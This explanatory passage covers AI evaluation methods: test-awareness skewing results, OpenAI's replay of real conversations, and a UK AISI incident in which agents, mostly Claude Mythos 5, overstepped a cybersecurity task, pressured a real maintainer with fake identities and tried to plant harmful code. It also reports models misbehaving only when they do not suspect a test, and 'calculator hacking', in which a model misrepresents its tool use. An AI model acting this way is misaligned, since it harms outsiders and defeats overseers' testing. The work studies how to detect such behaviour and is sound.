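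Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 60% of test runs but only 5% of real conversations, it will misbehave in 4% of test runs and 9.5% of real conversations. If the next version suspects a test in 90% of test runs, the rate measured in testing will fall to 1%. The developer would see a large improvement, even though the model still misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test.

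More careful design can make tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated setting, and none of the models tested could reliably tell its transcripts from those of real use. Later models may notice clues that these missed.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's solution is to build the test from real conversations. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated grader counts known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and a separate automated audit looks for new ones. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can see how accurate their forecast was.

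Replaying real conversations is close to what Brunswik wanted, because the test cases are a sample of the setting that matters. It also keeps some of the control of a benchmark, since researchers can give several models the same conversations. Models can't easily recognise the replays as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

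Williams and colleagues checked the replay method on several releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at what had happened in real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They compared replay with OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, and with the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model.

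| Comparison | Replay | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction for 13 large changes in forbidden content | 12 | 7 (difficult prompts) |
| More accurate rate for GPT-5.4, all 20 kinds of misbehaviour | 11 | 9 (no change) |
| The same, for the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 | 3 (no change) |

The difficult prompts predicted the direction of a change about as well as a coin toss. Replay did much better, but with only 13 changes, part of the difference could be luck.

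Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming no change. It did better on those whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but the researchers could pick these out only afterwards, and a developer about to release a model doesn't know which rates will change. This comparison also favours replay, because assuming no change must be wrong by at least that factor in every such case.

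The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 6.7. But the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

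Most of the largest errors arose because the replay set-up didn't match the real product, for example in how its tools worked. The researchers estimate that with a perfect match, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked about mattered less. They may matter more when a new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't, because people will then bring it new kinds of requests.

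Replay can also reveal problems nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, and they already knew about it when they ran the check.

Replay is no help with rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and calls it a complement to targeted tests. Replay also covers only the model's next reply, so it might miss harm that builds up over a long conversation as the model and user influence each other. However, early experiments with several replies didn't make the forecasts noticeably better.

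Privacy limits what replay covers and who can use it. For the ChatGPT forecasts, OpenAI removed identifying details and included only people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

Outsiders don't have these conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. OpenAI suspects that people who volunteered their chats brought up fewer sensitive matters, and that the way people use AI has changed a lot since those chats were collected.

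Agents are harder to replay because they change files and send requests to other computers. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the imitation for real responses 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the imitating model was given more information, such as the original code and past tool responses. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

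### A test that reached outsiders

In July 2026 a realistic test affected people who had no part in it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving agents a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it had left the agents' internet access on and the developers' safety filters off to measure the most the models could do. A skilled human attacker would also have internet access.

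The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, nine of them involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases little more than human vigilance prevented it.

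Faults in the test contributed to agents going beyond the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Unlike the developers in METR's trials, the maintainer had not agreed to take part. The institute now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, October 2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

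Even a test meant to be closed can reach outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

The institute did its follow-up research in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) first asked whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was a real person. They recreated the situation and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of direct or indirect evidence that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even though, with enough of this evidence, it usually answered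 that the attack would harm a real person when asked separately. A lack of information therefore doesn't explain its behaviour. The original incident could not have shown this, because it happened only once, with one set of facts.

The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

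Suspicion can also make a model look worse, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may see no harm in attacking them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver harmful code in 32%. Its rate against real targets might be lower. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because a model can be wrong about being in a simulation. Mythos 5, for example, had described the real people it was attacking as simulated.

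The open test showed that such behaviour can occur outside a simulation, and Mook thought that showing what can happen was a legitimate aim for an experiment. The closed tests let testers vary the facts and compare models safely, but they were easier to recognise as tests. A tester who wants both realism and safety has to put more work into the simulation.

### Testing in stages

No single method does everything, so several proposals combine methods in stages. In NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), testers first check what a model can do, then people deliberately try to make it fail, and finally people use it under more ordinary conditions. Laura Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2025 for an "evaluation science" that borrows from fields such as aviation and drug development. They want measures to relate to performance in real use, researchers to keep revising those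 measures as they learn more, and lasting institutions to support the work.

The order of the stages matters because the later ones expose more people to the model. Closed tests for dangerous behaviour come first, then replay, then a trial with a small group of willing users, and finally a wide release. When something unexpected happens late, testers can turn it into a controlled test for the next model, as OpenAI planned to do with sycophancy.

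Testing in stages protects people only if a bad result at any stage can stop the release. In April 2025, OpenAI already had several stages: offline tests, trials by experts, safety tests and an A/B test. They failed partly because OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the experts' doubts. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such doubts even when the A/B results look good, and it planned to add an early phase for users who volunteer.

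Testing in stages can also carry over the errors of human tests. If a hospital shortlists models by their exam scores, it will never try a capable model that missed the shortlist because the exam understated its ability. A first stage meant to find useful models should therefore exclude only the clearly unsuitable ones. In safety testing, understating ability is more dangerous than overstating it, because a capable model may pass as harmless. Testers looking for dangerous abilities should give the model good tools, plenty of time and several attempts, inside an environment it can't escape.

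### Which measure suits which decision

A company buying a model mostly needs to know how well it does the company's own work, including how long staff spend checking its output. A scientist studying a model needs to know why it succeeds or fails, and may learn more from an odd puzzle that no customer would ask about. Regulators also need results that they can check without relying on the developer.

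| Decision | Most suitable measure | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | Closed tests for dangerous behaviour, then replay of recent conversations, then a small release | Models may recognise the closed tests, and replay misses rare failures |
| Whether to buy one | A trial on a random sample of the buyer's own tasks, counting the time spent on checking and corrections | The sample is small, and the next model may make the result out of date |
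| How to regulate | Tests that independent evaluators run themselves, with unpublished questions and access to the developer's records | Evaluators depend on the developer for access |
| Forecasting progress | The same tasks for many generations of models, with the time each task takes people | Models eventually solve nearly all the tasks, and progress on tidy tasks may not carry over to work |
| Claims about cognition | Experiments that change one thing at a time, with people tested under matching conditions or with tests designed for AI | The result may hold only for the materials used |
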